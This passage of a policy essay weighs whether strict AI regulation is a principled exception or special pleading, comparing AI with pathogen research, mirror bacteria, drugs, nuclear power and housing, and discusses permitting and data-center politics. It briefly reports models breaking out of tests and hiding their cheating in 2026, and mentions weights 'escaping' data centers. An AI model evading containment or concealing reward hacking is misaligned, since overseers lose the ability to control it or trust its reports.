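Scientists have also proposed a ban on mirror life, which doesn't exist yet. Many of the molecules in living things could come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror organism would consist entirely of the reversed forms, some of which chemists can already make.

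In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in Science that mirror bacteria could be extraordinarily dangerous. Immune systems recognize microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defense against bacteria built from mirror-image molecules. The viruses that normally kill bacteria probably couldn't infect them either. The scientists recommended against creating mirror bacteria, or funding attempts to do so, unless strong evidence shows that the bacteria would be safe. They wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue because it may produce longer-lasting drugs.

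They thought building a mirror bacterium would take at least another decade. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working toward a mirror cell but stopped. The 2026 American policy adopted part of their proposal in a footnote that bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Some scientists consider a ban premature, according to Huxiu.

The call to ban mirror bacteria is the closest precedent for banning superintelligence before anyone builds it. In both cases, the people asking for a ban fear that humanity might not survive the first serious mistake. But mirror bacteria are much easier to give up than superintelligence. No company sells them, no patients are waiting for them, and chemists can get most of the expected medical benefits from the molecules alone. By the break-even test, even a small chance of catastrophe justifies a ban that gives up so little.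 The biologists can also test parts of their argument safely, for example by checking how immune cells respond to mirror molecules.

### Defining the forbidden work

Earlier American rules mostly covered listed pathogens or kinds of experiment. A list is easy to follow, but it misses anything nobody thought to include. The 2026 policy instead can apply to any pathogen, depending on what an experiment might produce. Gronvall objects that scientists often can't predict the result, which is why they do the experiment. Adapting a human virus to infect mice, a common step in testing vaccines, changes which species it infects. Whether that counts as dangerous depends on a guess about its possible effects on society.

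The policy isn't clear even about doubtful cases. In one place, it allows research that could produce a forbidden outcome, once the board has reviewed it. Such a project needs a plan for reducing its risks, but under the definitions at the end, that plan may not be used to permit "potential" research of that kind. The guidance may resolve the contradiction, but a scientist who has to sign a certificate under penalty of law has reason to worry about it.

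Lawmakers face the same choice with AI. A limit on the computing power used in training resembles a list, while a ban on models that could cause a catastrophe resembles the 2026 pathogen policy. Under such a ban, companies could describe a forbidden project as ordinary software, much as people disagreed about whether the pause covered the Wuhan work. A computing limit is therefore the better starting point, even though it has gaps.

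### Private money and foreign laboratories

All these pathogen rules work mainly through federal grants. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that federal rules generally don't cover privately funded research, except for a program that controls certain listed germs and toxins. Trump's 2025 order asked for a strategy on private research within 180 days. The 2026 policy says only that a group of officials will explore the matter and that stopping all such research would take a new law.

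Universities that receive federal money must report risky experiments even when someone else pays for them, or they could lose their grants. The policy can only encourage laboratories that take no federal money to follow similar rules. When the federal government restricted its funding for stem cell research in the 2000s, California paid for the work instead. Leading AI companies raise their money from investors and customers, so a similar condition on research grants would hardly affect them. An AI ban would have to apply to anyone who trains a large model, whoever pays for it.

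Grants gave the United States some influence abroad. Fouchier's team works in the Netherlands, and the NIH helped pay for the project in Wuhan. Cutting off a foreign laboratory ensures that American taxpayers won't pay for an accident there, but the laboratory can find another sponsor and no longer has to report to American officials. It is too early to know how much work has moved since 2025. AI controls may be easier to enforce abroad as long as frontier models need thousands of scarce chips whose supply a few countries control. Pathogen research doesn't depend on any comparable product.

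### "Solve this one first"

Before these bans, a skeptic on LessWrong suggested that people who hoped to stop dangerous AI through politics first try to win a ban on gain-of-function research, which he considered much easier. They would gain useful experience if they succeeded and lose their "dangerous optimism" sooner if they failed.

Someone who favored AI policy work answered that the pathogen ban might be harder. The NIH had run biology policy for decades and disliked outside advice, while officials who asked experts what to do about AI got no answer or conflicting ones. If building advanced AI cost more than a billion dollars, perhaps fewer than 20 Western companies could do it, and each would want the government to catch rivals that cheated. Another participant thought a pathogen ban was practically certain because intellectuals were easy to persuade, though it might take fifty years.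 A third pointed out that the 2014 pause had covered only federal funding and had ended after three years. He thought a few scientists whose careers were at stake had fought harder than the public, which barely cared.

The campaign partly succeeded fifteen years after the bird flu papers, and the ban shows that determined specialists can't always block a restriction. But it came after a pandemic that killed millions and that many Americans blame on a laboratory, while people who fear superintelligence want governments to act before any such disaster. They would also face much stronger opponents. Officials could stop most virologists' work by withholding government grants, but an AI ban would have to stop companies worth more than a trillion dollars from selling their main product.

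## Is the exception principled or special pleading?

Special pleading means claiming an exemption from a general rule without a relevant difference to justify it. People who make exceptions for both AI and dangerous pathogens may still be doing this, since both exceptions could be unjustified.

### The charge

Every strictly regulated field had advocates who said it was uniquely dangerous. Rationalists conclude from the results in medicine, housing and nuclear power that officials knew too little and feared blame too much. Officials know even less about AI than about drugs. Yet rationalists make an exception for AI, which they have been writing about for twenty years, and would give officials more power over it than the FDA has over drugs.

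John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, bases his version on the claim that nobody has ever foreseen the social and political effects of a major invention. In a 2024 essay on AI, much of which Sooran quotes in *Cochrane’s Law*, he asks whether a safety regulator in 1910 could have written the rules for the Boeing 737 without ending air travel. Engineers and officials learned from crashes instead, and he expects the same with AI. The law that Sooran names after him is that governments shouldn't regulate a new technology until people have enough experience to understand its full impact.

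In July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now*, signed by economists including sixteen Nobel laureates, called for preparations for AI's economic effects. Cochrane attacked the statement in a Cato Institute interview, *AI Must We Act Now*, because the signers admitted that nobody knew what AI would do and still wanted to steer it. He asked what market failure they had found, and predicted that an official with the power to approve a chatbot would begin by asking it who really won the 2020 election. That is a good objection to licensing chatbots, though a limit on training would give officials less opportunity to censor.

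Robin Hanson, an economist who used to share a blog with Yudkowsky, applies a more general rule in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*: people should usually wait until a problem appears in a substantial form, partly because they will have more resources by then. He allows exceptions, so for him the dispute is about whether AI is one. A passage quoted in *Robin Hanson Asks Why Not Wait on AI Risk* compares worries about AI to older worries about admitting too many immigrants or letting the young question tradition. One reader of *What Are Reasonable AI Fears*, a LessWrong discussion of a later Hanson essay, complained that Hanson recommended waiting without answering people's reasons for thinking it was dangerous.

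Some of Scott Alexander's readers accused him of special pleading when he backed California's SB 1047. He began *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* by joking that if the state's senate declared the sky blue, he would start to wonder whether it was green. But he accepted the view of Zvi Mowshowitz, who had read the bill closely, that it was pretty good. One reader replied that oversight goes wrong even in medicine, "as you have written about FDA", and that Alexander was now assuming officials would keep their rules up to date. Another commenter said that if the law had passed a year earlier, there would be an "invisible graveyard" of competitors to OpenAI's GPT-4.

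Alexander answered that OpenAI might need one or two extra employees to run the bill's tests. He compared the tests to Phase 1 drug trials, which are small early safety trials, and said that a law requiring only those would be reasonable, especially if drugs harmed people other than the user. This is a good reply because he states a general principle and accepts what it implies for drugs. But it only justifies mild rules, not anything as strict as Plan A.

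### Four criteria, applied to eight fields

An exception is principled if its supporters state their criteria in general terms and then accept the answer in every field, including answers they dislike. The arguments about consent and irreversible mistakes suggest four questions to ask about the worst plausible outcome:

- Would it harm people all over the world who never agreed to the risk?
- Would society as a whole, and not just the victims, be unable to recover?
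- Would people have no smaller failures to learn from beforehand?
- Would the loss be too large for companies, insurers and governments to compensate?

| Field | Worldwide harm without consent | Irreversible for society | No small failures to learn from | No possible compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | Rarely | No | No | Rarely |
| Zoning | No | No | No | No |
| Nuclear reactors | Partly | No | No | Partly |
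| Genetically modified crops | Disputed | Disputed | No | No |
| Dangerous pathogen research | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Disputed | Partly | Yes |
| Today's chatbots | Disputed | Mostly no | No | Disputed |
| Superintelligence | Yes, if the fears are right | Yes, if the fears are right | Disputed | Yes, if the fears are right |

Fallout from a reactor crosses borders but doesn't threaten everyone. An accident like Fukushima costs more than a utility can pay, though a rich government can cover much of it.

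Genetically modified crops are harder to classify. Their pollen and seeds can spread to other countries, and their genes may persist in wild plants after farmers stop growing them. People have eaten these crops for about thirty years without good evidence of harm. Cochrane blames Europe's near-ban for discouraging poorer countries from growing rice with added vitamin A, which could prevent blindness in children. His claim that the rice has already saved the sight of millions can't be right, because farmers have hardly grown it. Even general criteria can give a bad answer if the facts are wrong. Someone filling in the table in 1990, for example, might reasonably have put "yes" in two of these cells and supported rules that turned out to be unnecessary.

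A pandemic that started in a laboratory would probably leave most people alive, but the new strain might circulate for decades. Scientists can learn from small laboratory accidents, but not if the first serious one starts the pandemic. People disagree about whether a full-scale nuclear war would end civilization through cold and famine or kill hundreds of millions without ending it. Governments have learned from Hiroshima and several near misses, but nobody can practice a full-scale war.

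For today's chatbots, the difficult cases involve hacking. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, Dean Ball imagines a criminal using an Anthropic model to do $5 trillion of damage. The company was worth about $800 billion when he wrote, so its entire value would have covered only 16 percent of the damage. Governments could pay some of the rest. People have been able to learn from many smaller chatbot failures, and companies can withdraw a chatbot unless they have released its weights.

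Yudkowsky and some of his readers disagreed about whether those smaller failures also teach people enough about superintelligence. These readers thought practice on weaker systems would help a good deal.

The test supports strict control of nuclear weapons, dangerous pathogen research and, if the fears are right, superintelligence, but not strict rules on apartments or most drugs. Nobody invented these criteria to single out AI. Arrow and Fisher's 1974 analysis of irreversible decisions was about land development, and Shavell's work in the 1980s on people who can't pay for the harm they cause applied to any kind of accident. Someone who uses all four criteria consistently therefore isn't engaged in special pleading. But a rationalist who wants hardly any rules for reactors, or a license for every chatbot, would fail the test.

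Cochrane has trouble with consistency too. In the essay on AI, he writes that gain-of-function research turned out to be "the one needing regulating", because he thinks a human-engineered virus almost certainly caused the Covid-19 pandemic. If he is right, people gained the experience that Cochrane's Law requires only after millions had died. His exception for viruses therefore fits the four criteria but not Cochrane's Law.

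The complaint about officials still applies, though, because a danger can meet all four criteria while the people in charge of controlling it remain ignorant and afraid of blame. A consistent critic of the FDA should therefore be as suspicious of AI rules as of drug rules, and should want the AI rules to be narrow and easy to repeal. One of Alexander's readers said he would have far fewer objections to SB 1047 if it named a few top laboratories and set clearer standards with an expiration date.

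### What if superintelligence isn't coming?

Someone can accept all four criteria and still object that superintelligence is imaginary and doesn't belong in the table. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known argument of this kind in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They consider superintelligence, as usually described, an incoherent idea. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal.

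They expect AI to change the economy over decades, because companies have to turn a new method into products and then reorganize their work to use them. Electric power barely raised measured productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings around it. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours.

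This argument is stronger for jobs than for catastrophes. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2026 sequel, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), agrees that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to adopt AI. Models also broke out of tests in 2026 even though their developers had tried to contain them, which is evidence against the claim that keeping control of AI will take no technical breakthrough.

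Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to estimates of AI risk is harder to answer. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of past ones, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Nobody can do either for an AI catastrophe, so people's estimates are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a liberal state shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think this is why many scholars opposed SB 1047, whose supporters relied on fears those scholars didn't share.

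Supporters of AI controls can make both points against their opponents. If nobody can justify an estimate of 10 percent, nobody can justify one of 0.1 percent either. And a company that builds superintelligence puts other people's lives at risk because of its own controversial belief that it can control the system.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient, meaning better able to withstand and recover from attacks, than keep AI in a few hands. For example, hospitals and power companies would get help finding their security flaws, and sellers of synthetic DNA would screen orders. These measures work whether an attacker uses a licensed company's model or a stolen one. If everyone depended on the same few models, one flaw could expose everyone, as when computer worms spread among Windows machines in the 2000s. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some of the policies they favor,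 such as releasing open models, could make a superintelligence harder to control.

The sequel lists three things that make a government's intervention extraordinary: it restricts people because of harm that hasn't happened yet, it falls on people other than those who would do the harm, and it bypasses the normal democratic process. The June 2026 ban on Claude Fable seems to fit all three, since officials acted without a new law to prevent hacking that somebody else might do. Narayanan and Kapoor don't reject every restriction. They think letting the government test a model before its release could give defenders time to prepare, but that rivals will match a new ability within months anyway.

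*AI is Not Normal Technology* calls the view that AI is normal technology "deeply wrong" but says its proponents' policies may be right, because a country facing an abnormally powerful technology can't risk slowing its own defenses. People who disagree completely about superintelligence can therefore support the same policies.

### The record of past alarms

Cochrane told the Cato Institute that a new catastrophe appears "just over the horizon" every five years, and always seems to require research money and regulation. His examples include overpopulation, exhausted resources, nuclear power and climate change. Climate change is an odd example, since he says in the same interview that the world has a climate problem because people were too afraid of nuclear power.

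Narayanan and Kapoor add the example of encryption. In the 1990s the American government feared that criminals would use it to hide from the police. The government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed giving itself a way to read private messages, and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later officials undid most of this, and online banking now depends on encryption.

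Other warnings proved correct. People feared that terrorists would use dynamite, and bombings soon followed. In the 1920s, several scientists warned that lead in gasoline would slowly poison the public, but companies kept selling leaded gasoline for decades. In 1974, two chemists calculated that the gases in spray cans would damage the ozone layer. The United States banned most of those sprays in 1978, seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. That ban contradicts Cochrane's Law, and it worked, but it relied on chemistry that scientists understood far better than anyone understands superintelligence.

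The fears about mass starvation, exhausted resources, modified crops and encryption were mostly wrong, as was the recurring fear that machines would cause permanent mass unemployment. The fears about dynamite, lead, ozone and the climate were mostly right. The fears about nuclear power fall in between, because serious accidents happened but killed far fewer people than coal. This five-to-four split is weak evidence about AI, because anyone could choose different examples. Any such list also excludes correct predictions of human extinction, since nobody would survive to record them.

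Alexander has complained about people who tell him that earlier generations wrongly feared coffee, so AI must be safe too. A better version of their argument is that false alarms are common, so people should give new warnings less credence. But if only one in twenty warnings of a worldwide catastrophe is right, a new one still implies a 5 percent chance of disaster. Past false alarms are a reason to ask for better evidence, but not to ignore the warning.

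### Narrower exceptions

Ball shows how a libertarian can make an exception for AI without expecting it to cause human extinction. In *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024), he called the dangers SB 1047 described "the stuff of science fiction". These included models that commit crimes on their own and model weights that "escape" from data centers. By 2026 he still opposed rules on algorithmic discrimination, pricing and misinformation, but he made an exception for catastrophes that people might cause by misusing AI, such as attacks on banks and power plants and, probably soon, biological weapons. The exception doesn't cover an AI system that wants to kill or enslave humanity.

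One of his reasons is the externality that the $5 trillion example illustrates, and another is that states exist in large part to provide national defense. The reason he thinks may matter most is political. He believes that once security agencies realize what frontier AI can do, they will try to control it and perhaps keep it for themselves. Libertarians who deny the danger would then have no say in how far the state goes. He wants private institutions to stand between the government and the laboratories. The ban on Claude Fable supports his prediction that the state will get involved, but it is too early to say whether private auditors can restrain it.

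Ball also told Wiblin that some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive within 20 years, and that a democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive". He can hold both views because he doubts that superintelligence would be an existential risk. Someone who shares his timeline but not his doubt about the risk has much less reason to wait before regulating.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue for preparing to regulate AI rather than regulating it now. They reject strict precaution because it ignores the harm regulation can do, and they think officials are bad at predicting technology. For example, Congress passed a law on home taping in 1992 that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. But they think people who would leave everything to the market tacitly assume AI will never become very powerful.

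They would spend almost any amount of public money on preparation because they think even a 5 percent chance of helping would justify it. Laboratories would report their safety results to the government, and employees could warn officials about serious dangers without losing their jobs. They say an abandoned Biden-era reporting rule would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. They like rules that take effect only if a specified danger appears.

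They would also let an agency decide which models count as frontier models. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the bill's passage, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after reportedly spending less than $6 million on the main training run. An agency could have changed the definition faster than a legislature. Critics of the FDA worry about this kind of discretion because an agency that can update a definition can also keep expanding it. Anyone who thinks we have only one chance to get superintelligence right will also doubt that a specified danger would appear in time.

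### What the critics put up with

In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander accuses his opponents of inconsistency in turn. As far as he knows, none of the people who call Plan A's chip tracking Orwellian protested the Trump administration's January 2026 chip rules. Banks already collect so much information that Alexander's bank knows who sold him a $9.99 sandwich. He also describes how about a dozen OpenAI employees discussed whether to report a ChatGPT user to the police. They didn't report the user, who killed eight people in Canada months later.

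This is a fair challenge to someone who accepts surveillance by banks but thinks inspecting a chip factory leads to tyranny. It is weaker against a consistent libertarian, who may dislike all of these practices, and Alexander mentions that the cryptocurrency movement tried to escape the banking rules. Some people may also have said nothing about the January rules because they hadn't heard of them. Alexander admits he doesn't remember hearing about them, although he tries to follow chip news.

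His banking example also gives critics a reason to worry. A reader of his SB 1047 post pointed out that the government set its threshold for financial surveillance at $10,000 in 1970 and has never raised it, and estimated that inflation alone would have brought it to about $80,000. Banks therefore now report transactions worth much less than those the rule first covered. Similarly, as chips improve, a fixed threshold for computing power that once applied only to giant data centers could eventually cover a home computer.

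## Campaigning for more building and less AI at once

A campaigner may want faster approval for apartments and power plants but also want limits on AI. Even if the campaigner has good reasons for treating AI as an exception, listeners may take in only one of these positions. Zvi Mowshowitz described this problem in his June 2023 essay "The Dial of Progress".

### The idea of a single dial

The economist Tyler Cowen and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, both of whom Mowshowitz admired, had just responded to warnings about AI with arguments he found bizarrely poor. He theorized that they didn't expect the public to follow a careful argument. In his account of their view, public debate has a single dial that sets how freely people may build and invent in every field. Ideally, people would turn it up and make a narrow exception for AI that could kill everyone. But the public can't grasp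 the exception, so a warning about AI turns the dial down for housing and energy too. It also leads to AI rules that favor established companies and block useful products without stopping the dangerous ones. Anyone who believes this should promote progress in public and leave extinction risk to experts working quietly.

Mowshowitz thinks this is partly true. He recalls that during the Covid-19 pandemic, most people argued about whether to do more or less against the virus, when they should have asked which precautions worked. But they gradually became more sensible about cleaning surfaces and meeting outdoors. He credits the people who kept defending the sensible version of each rule and criticizing the foolish one.

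He also wrote that if there were only one dial, he would turn it up as far as it was ever likely to go, even though that would speed up AI. He expects prosperous and hopeful people to make better decisions about AI than frightened ones. Someone who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone couldn't accept that risk.

He then suggested some trades. People who worry about AI would campaign harder for housing, energy and medicine, and work more with laboratories and officials than through mass appeals. Instead of a slowdown, they might ask companies to spend as much on safety as on making AI more capable, a ratio the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had proposed. In return, the other side would concentrate on fields like housing, support private safety work, and politely decline to discuss extinction instead of arguing badly about it. One reader doubted that safety researchers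 could keep their side of the bargain, since a mass movement against AI might form whether they wanted one or not.

Another reader rejected the idea that societies can only speed up or slow down all technology together, because they had slowed nuclear power and genetic engineering without stopping other technologies. He added that if people really could see only that one choice, they should slow it all down, because people who can't tell one technology from another couldn't safely handle increasingly dangerous ones.

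### What Cowen and Andreessen wrote

Mowshowitz was guessing at motives. His best evidence about Cowen comes from March 2020, when Robin Hanson wanted to let small groups deliberately infect themselves with Covid-19 and then isolate. Cowen applied the single-dial theory to the pandemic, replying that in practice Hanson's plan would mean letting the virus spread, because "only a very blunt set of messages can be sent".

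In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), published on Marginal Revolution, Cowen wrote that nobody can foresee the effects of a change as large as AI, so every specific forecast, including extinction, is unlikely. He thought the calm of recent decades was ending with or without AI, and that waiting would risk letting China take the lead. He also supported work on making AI safe and had funded some of it. He asked what kind of civilization turns away from more intelligence, and seemed to treat refusing AI as a sign of a wider loss of confidence.

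Cowen's newspaper column three months later, *What the AI ‘extinction’ warning gets wrong*, fits the dial theory even less. He predicted that talk of extinction would attract national-security officials, who would speed AI up to beat foreign rivals. The dial theory predicts the opposite. By 2026 security officials had become involved, though they held some models back. Cowen also said plainly that he didn't think AI's current path risked extinction, which explains his position more simply than a hidden strategy does.

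Andreessen's position didn't depend on a theory about the public either. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), on the website of his firm, a16z, he argued that the fear of killer AI is a category error because AI is code that people own and control, and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. His warning there about a slippery slope concerned limits on speech. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, he said he would change his mind if an AI system started doing "incredibly devious things that it has decided to do". Models have since broken out of tests and hidden their cheating, which is fairly close to what he described. His disagreement with Mowshowitz was therefore mostly about facts.

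In October 2023, four months after Mowshowitz's essay, Andreessen came much closer to treating views on all technologies as a single stance for or against technology. 404 Media quoted a manifesto in which he listed "existential risk", "sustainability" and "de-growth" among the names of one six-decade campaign against technology. From the New World's *The Enemies of Progress* goes further and lists opponents of nuclear power, officials who delay drugs and people who want to slow AI together as enemies.

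Some people do treat progress as a single cause, but Mowshowitz's theory fits Cowen poorly. When a reader of Mowshowitz's Substack objected that Cowen takes careful positions on immigration, Mowshowitz replied that the theory allows some nuance. That makes the theory hard to test, because both blunt and careful statements then fit it.

### Effective altruists and the progress movement

Effective altruism and the progress movement, both close to this dispute, share many members and habits. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many have concluded that preventing extinction matters most. The progress movement, also called progress studies, wants more science, technology and economic growth. It overlaps with the YIMBYs ("yes in my back yard"), who want to legalize more housing, and with the abundance agenda, which aims to remove legal barriers to housing, energy, infrastructure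 and science.

*The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue!* is a June 2024 debate between Clara Collier, who edits the magazine Asterisk and spoke for effective altruism, and Jason Crawford, who founded Roots of Progress. Crawford said that "there is not a single dial of progress" and that people can and should steer which technologies they create. Both liked the same examples, such as germ-killing ultraviolet lamps and security checks on machines that make DNA. Collier recalled telling friends that progress people might fund a study of the lamps because colds make workers less productive, whereas effective altruists wanted protection from an engineered pandemic. Two days later, Crawford posted the argument about colds.

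Crawford and Collier disagreed about how much anyone can know about the risk from AI. Crawford said his movement often refuses to put a probability on an AI catastrophe because there are too many unknowns. Collier also distrusts precise numbers, but replied that the worry is based on existing systems and how they might develop over a few years or decades. She argued that calling the risk unknowable implies that nobody can tell whether to expect an upheaval or a few more centuries of business as usual.

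Crawford wanted thorough tests before a model's release and monitoring afterward. But he opposed licensing chips, data centers or training runs, and opposed any new agency whose approval AI systems would need. He pointed to Underwriters Laboratories, a private body whose engineers began testing electrical parts in the late 19th century and greatly reduced fires. That precedent works for products whose customers or insurers can insist on its safety label, but is less help when a developer doesn't want testing and could endanger people who never buy the product.

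Collier had no fixed position on particular laws, though she noted that competent regulators had been good for aviation. She called the overregulation of American nuclear power a terrible mistake and traced it partly to reasonable fears about nuclear weapons. She said that campaigners who warn of a real danger can't easily control how strongly people react.

Much of the disagreement is about how easily progress can be stopped. Crawford thinks effective altruists see it as nearly unstoppable, and believe even a great effort would delay AI by only a decade or two. Members of his own movement think inventive periods usually end unless people protect them. If he is right, a restriction meant to be temporary does more harm than its supporters expect. He warned that effective altruists could become "neo-Luddites" in practice while remaining enthusiastic about technology.

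### Organizations that work on both

One way to pursue both agendas is through separate organizations. Mowshowitz's group, Balsa Research, works on shipping law, while he writes about AI elsewhere. Balsa Research's *Keeping Up Against the Joneses* (2025) reports that the group spent about $143,000 in 2025, including $45,000 on research grants and nothing on Mowshowitz. Balsa was trying to raise $200,000. Its staff believe lawmakers have too little time to repeal bad laws and write good replacements, so they pay economists to study the Jones Act and are preparing a binder of evidence for Congress.

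In 2025 Balsa turned to fighting a federal proposal that would have applied similar restrictions to as much as a fifth of American exports by sea. Officials dropped nearly all of it, and Balsa claims part of the credit. The government later suspended the Jones Act itself, most recently until November 15, 2026. According to Balsa, the voyages this allowed did not affect the operations of the ships the law protects. Free-market campaigners, who need not agree with Mowshowitz about AI, have started using Balsa's work. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Jones Act Brief* (2026) cites it for the figure that the United States builds less than 0.1 percent of the world's commercial shipping.

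The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank founded in 2022, aims to speed up science, technology and industry while safeguarding humanity's future. Its researchers have argued both for cheaper nuclear construction and for export controls on AI chips. In 2024 they proposed "special compute zones", where AI companies would get power and permits quickly, along with stronger security against the theft of their models.

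Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has much more money than Balsa. It gives away much of the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In February 2025 it invited researchers to apply for about $40 million in grants for technical work on AI safety. A month later it announced a fund of at least $120 million over three years for abundance and growth, which it said was meant to speed up economic growth and scientific progress and lower the cost of living. That fund alone comes to $40 million a year, about 280 times what Balsa spent in 2025.

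Donors who support both causes still have to choose between them and other charities. Collier puts the cost of saving a life through the best global health charities at about $3,000. At that rate, $120 million would save about 40,000 people, so the abundance fund has to do a lot of good to be the better choice. She thinks progress work probably can do that much good, but she doesn't want to assume it.

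### Power plants and data centers

The two agendas conflict most directly over electricity. A new power plant or transmission line can serve homes, factories or AI data centers, and a law that speeds up permits usually helps all of them. *The Enemies of Progress* lists energy permitting laws among those now holding AI back.

The SPEED Act, which the House passed in December 2025, would narrow the environmental reviews that NEPA requires and shorten the time opponents have to sue. Crawford names NEPA reform as a common goal of the progress movement, and Balsa plans to work on it too, though Mowshowitz wants limits on frontier models. Some House conservatives fought the bill because, according to DredgeWire, they feared it would remove barriers to offshore wind. A YIMBY who fears superintelligence has the same problem, since a general reform also helps projects that its supporters dislike.

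Scott Alexander's rule of thumb, that ten times as much computing power is worth one to two years of progress, gives a rough idea of how much faster AI might advance. Suppose, as an invented example, that easier permits let AI companies run 20 percent more chips than they otherwise could:

time gained = (1 to 2 years) × log₁₀(1.2) = about 1 to 2 months

Someone who expects a short delay to AI to save many lives could reasonably oppose the reform. But blocking it would also delay cheaper power for everyone else, including the clean energy that would replace coal.

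Data center bans raise the same issue. In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centers. People who live near proposed sites often want local bans because they worry about noise, water and electricity bills. AI safety campaigners could gain many allies by joining them.

Yudkowsky doesn't think a state ban on data centers would stop superintelligence. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he argues that AI companies are short of chips, not land. Nvidia sells every AI chip it can make, so if one state refuses a data center, the chips go somewhere else. He grants that a ban may keep local electricity cheaper for a while, but writes that "it won't stop the end of the world."

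If Yudkowsky is right that chips are the main constraint, local data center bans won't slow AI much and faster permits won't speed it up much, because companies will have the same number of chips wherever they plug them in. If electricity is the main constraint, as *The Enemies of Progress* implies, faster permits would speed up AI more, but a broad enough ban on data centers would also cause a real delay. A campaigner can't consistently dismiss local bans as useless while treating every new power plant as a serious danger. Both constraints probably matter to some degree, and a national ban would disrupt more projects than a local one, but companies could still build abroad unless the ban also covered chip exports.

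Local bans are also weak as a safety measure because a company can satisfy neighbors who worry about their bills by paying for its own power plant, without making its AI any safer. Campaigners who help residents block a data center only move some chips to another state, and they strengthen the hearings and lawsuits that other residents use against apartments, which is a major setback for a YIMBY.

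The conflict would mostly disappear if governments limited the training of frontier models directly. A new gas plant would do little to help a company build a larger model if it could not legally train one, and other customers could use the power. Neither MIRI's draft treaty nor Plan A relies on electricity being scarce. Without limits on training, faster permits help AI companies race, so it matters whether the training limits or the permitting reforms become law first.

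Governments can also attach safety conditions to the permits. In January 2025 President Biden offered federal land for AI data centers to companies that met security standards and assessed their models' implications for national security. President Trump revoked that order in July, ending those obligations, and told agencies to speed up approvals for large data centers. Anyone who supports the bargain because of its safety conditions should therefore want them in a statute, which a new president couldn't revoke alone.

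### Does one campaign hurt the other?

Politicians can restrict AI while loosening rules elsewhere, and California offers the best evidence. State senator Scott Wiener wrote the AI bills SB 1047 and SB 53, as well as the law that allows apartments near transit stops. The governor signed SB 53 and the apartment law less than two weeks apart in 2025. In June of that year, the governor of Texas signed a mild AI law and a law allowing more apartments. The Trump administration banned Claude Fable in June 2026, and a month later its nuclear regulator proposed dropping the ALARA radiation standard.

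These examples don't rule out a smaller effect on public opinion. Wiener is unusually committed to both causes, and his housing bills might have passed more easily without his work on AI. Researchers could test this by showing a warning about AI to half of a random sample, then asking everyone whether they would allow new apartments and reactors. If the single-dial theory is right, those who read the warning should be less willing to allow either.

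Collier's nuclear example suggests that fear spreads more easily between related technologies. People who feared bombs came to fear reactors, but they kept buying cars and computers. Fear of AI is therefore more likely to block a useful medical program, through rules written for superintelligence, than an apartment building. Campaigners can reduce that risk by naming the systems they want to restrict, but they can't eliminate it, because opponents and legislators will also influence what the public hears.

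Working for more building might make warnings about AI more persuasive, because someone who has spent years trying to legalize housing is harder to dismiss as an enemy of technology. There is little evidence for this. Americans for Prosperity's use of Balsa's shipping figures shows that free-market groups will accept help from someone who wants AI controls, but not that they will listen to that person about AI. Andreessen's manifesto, published after Mowshowitz offered his trades, suggests that some opponents won't make the distinction however often supporters explain it.
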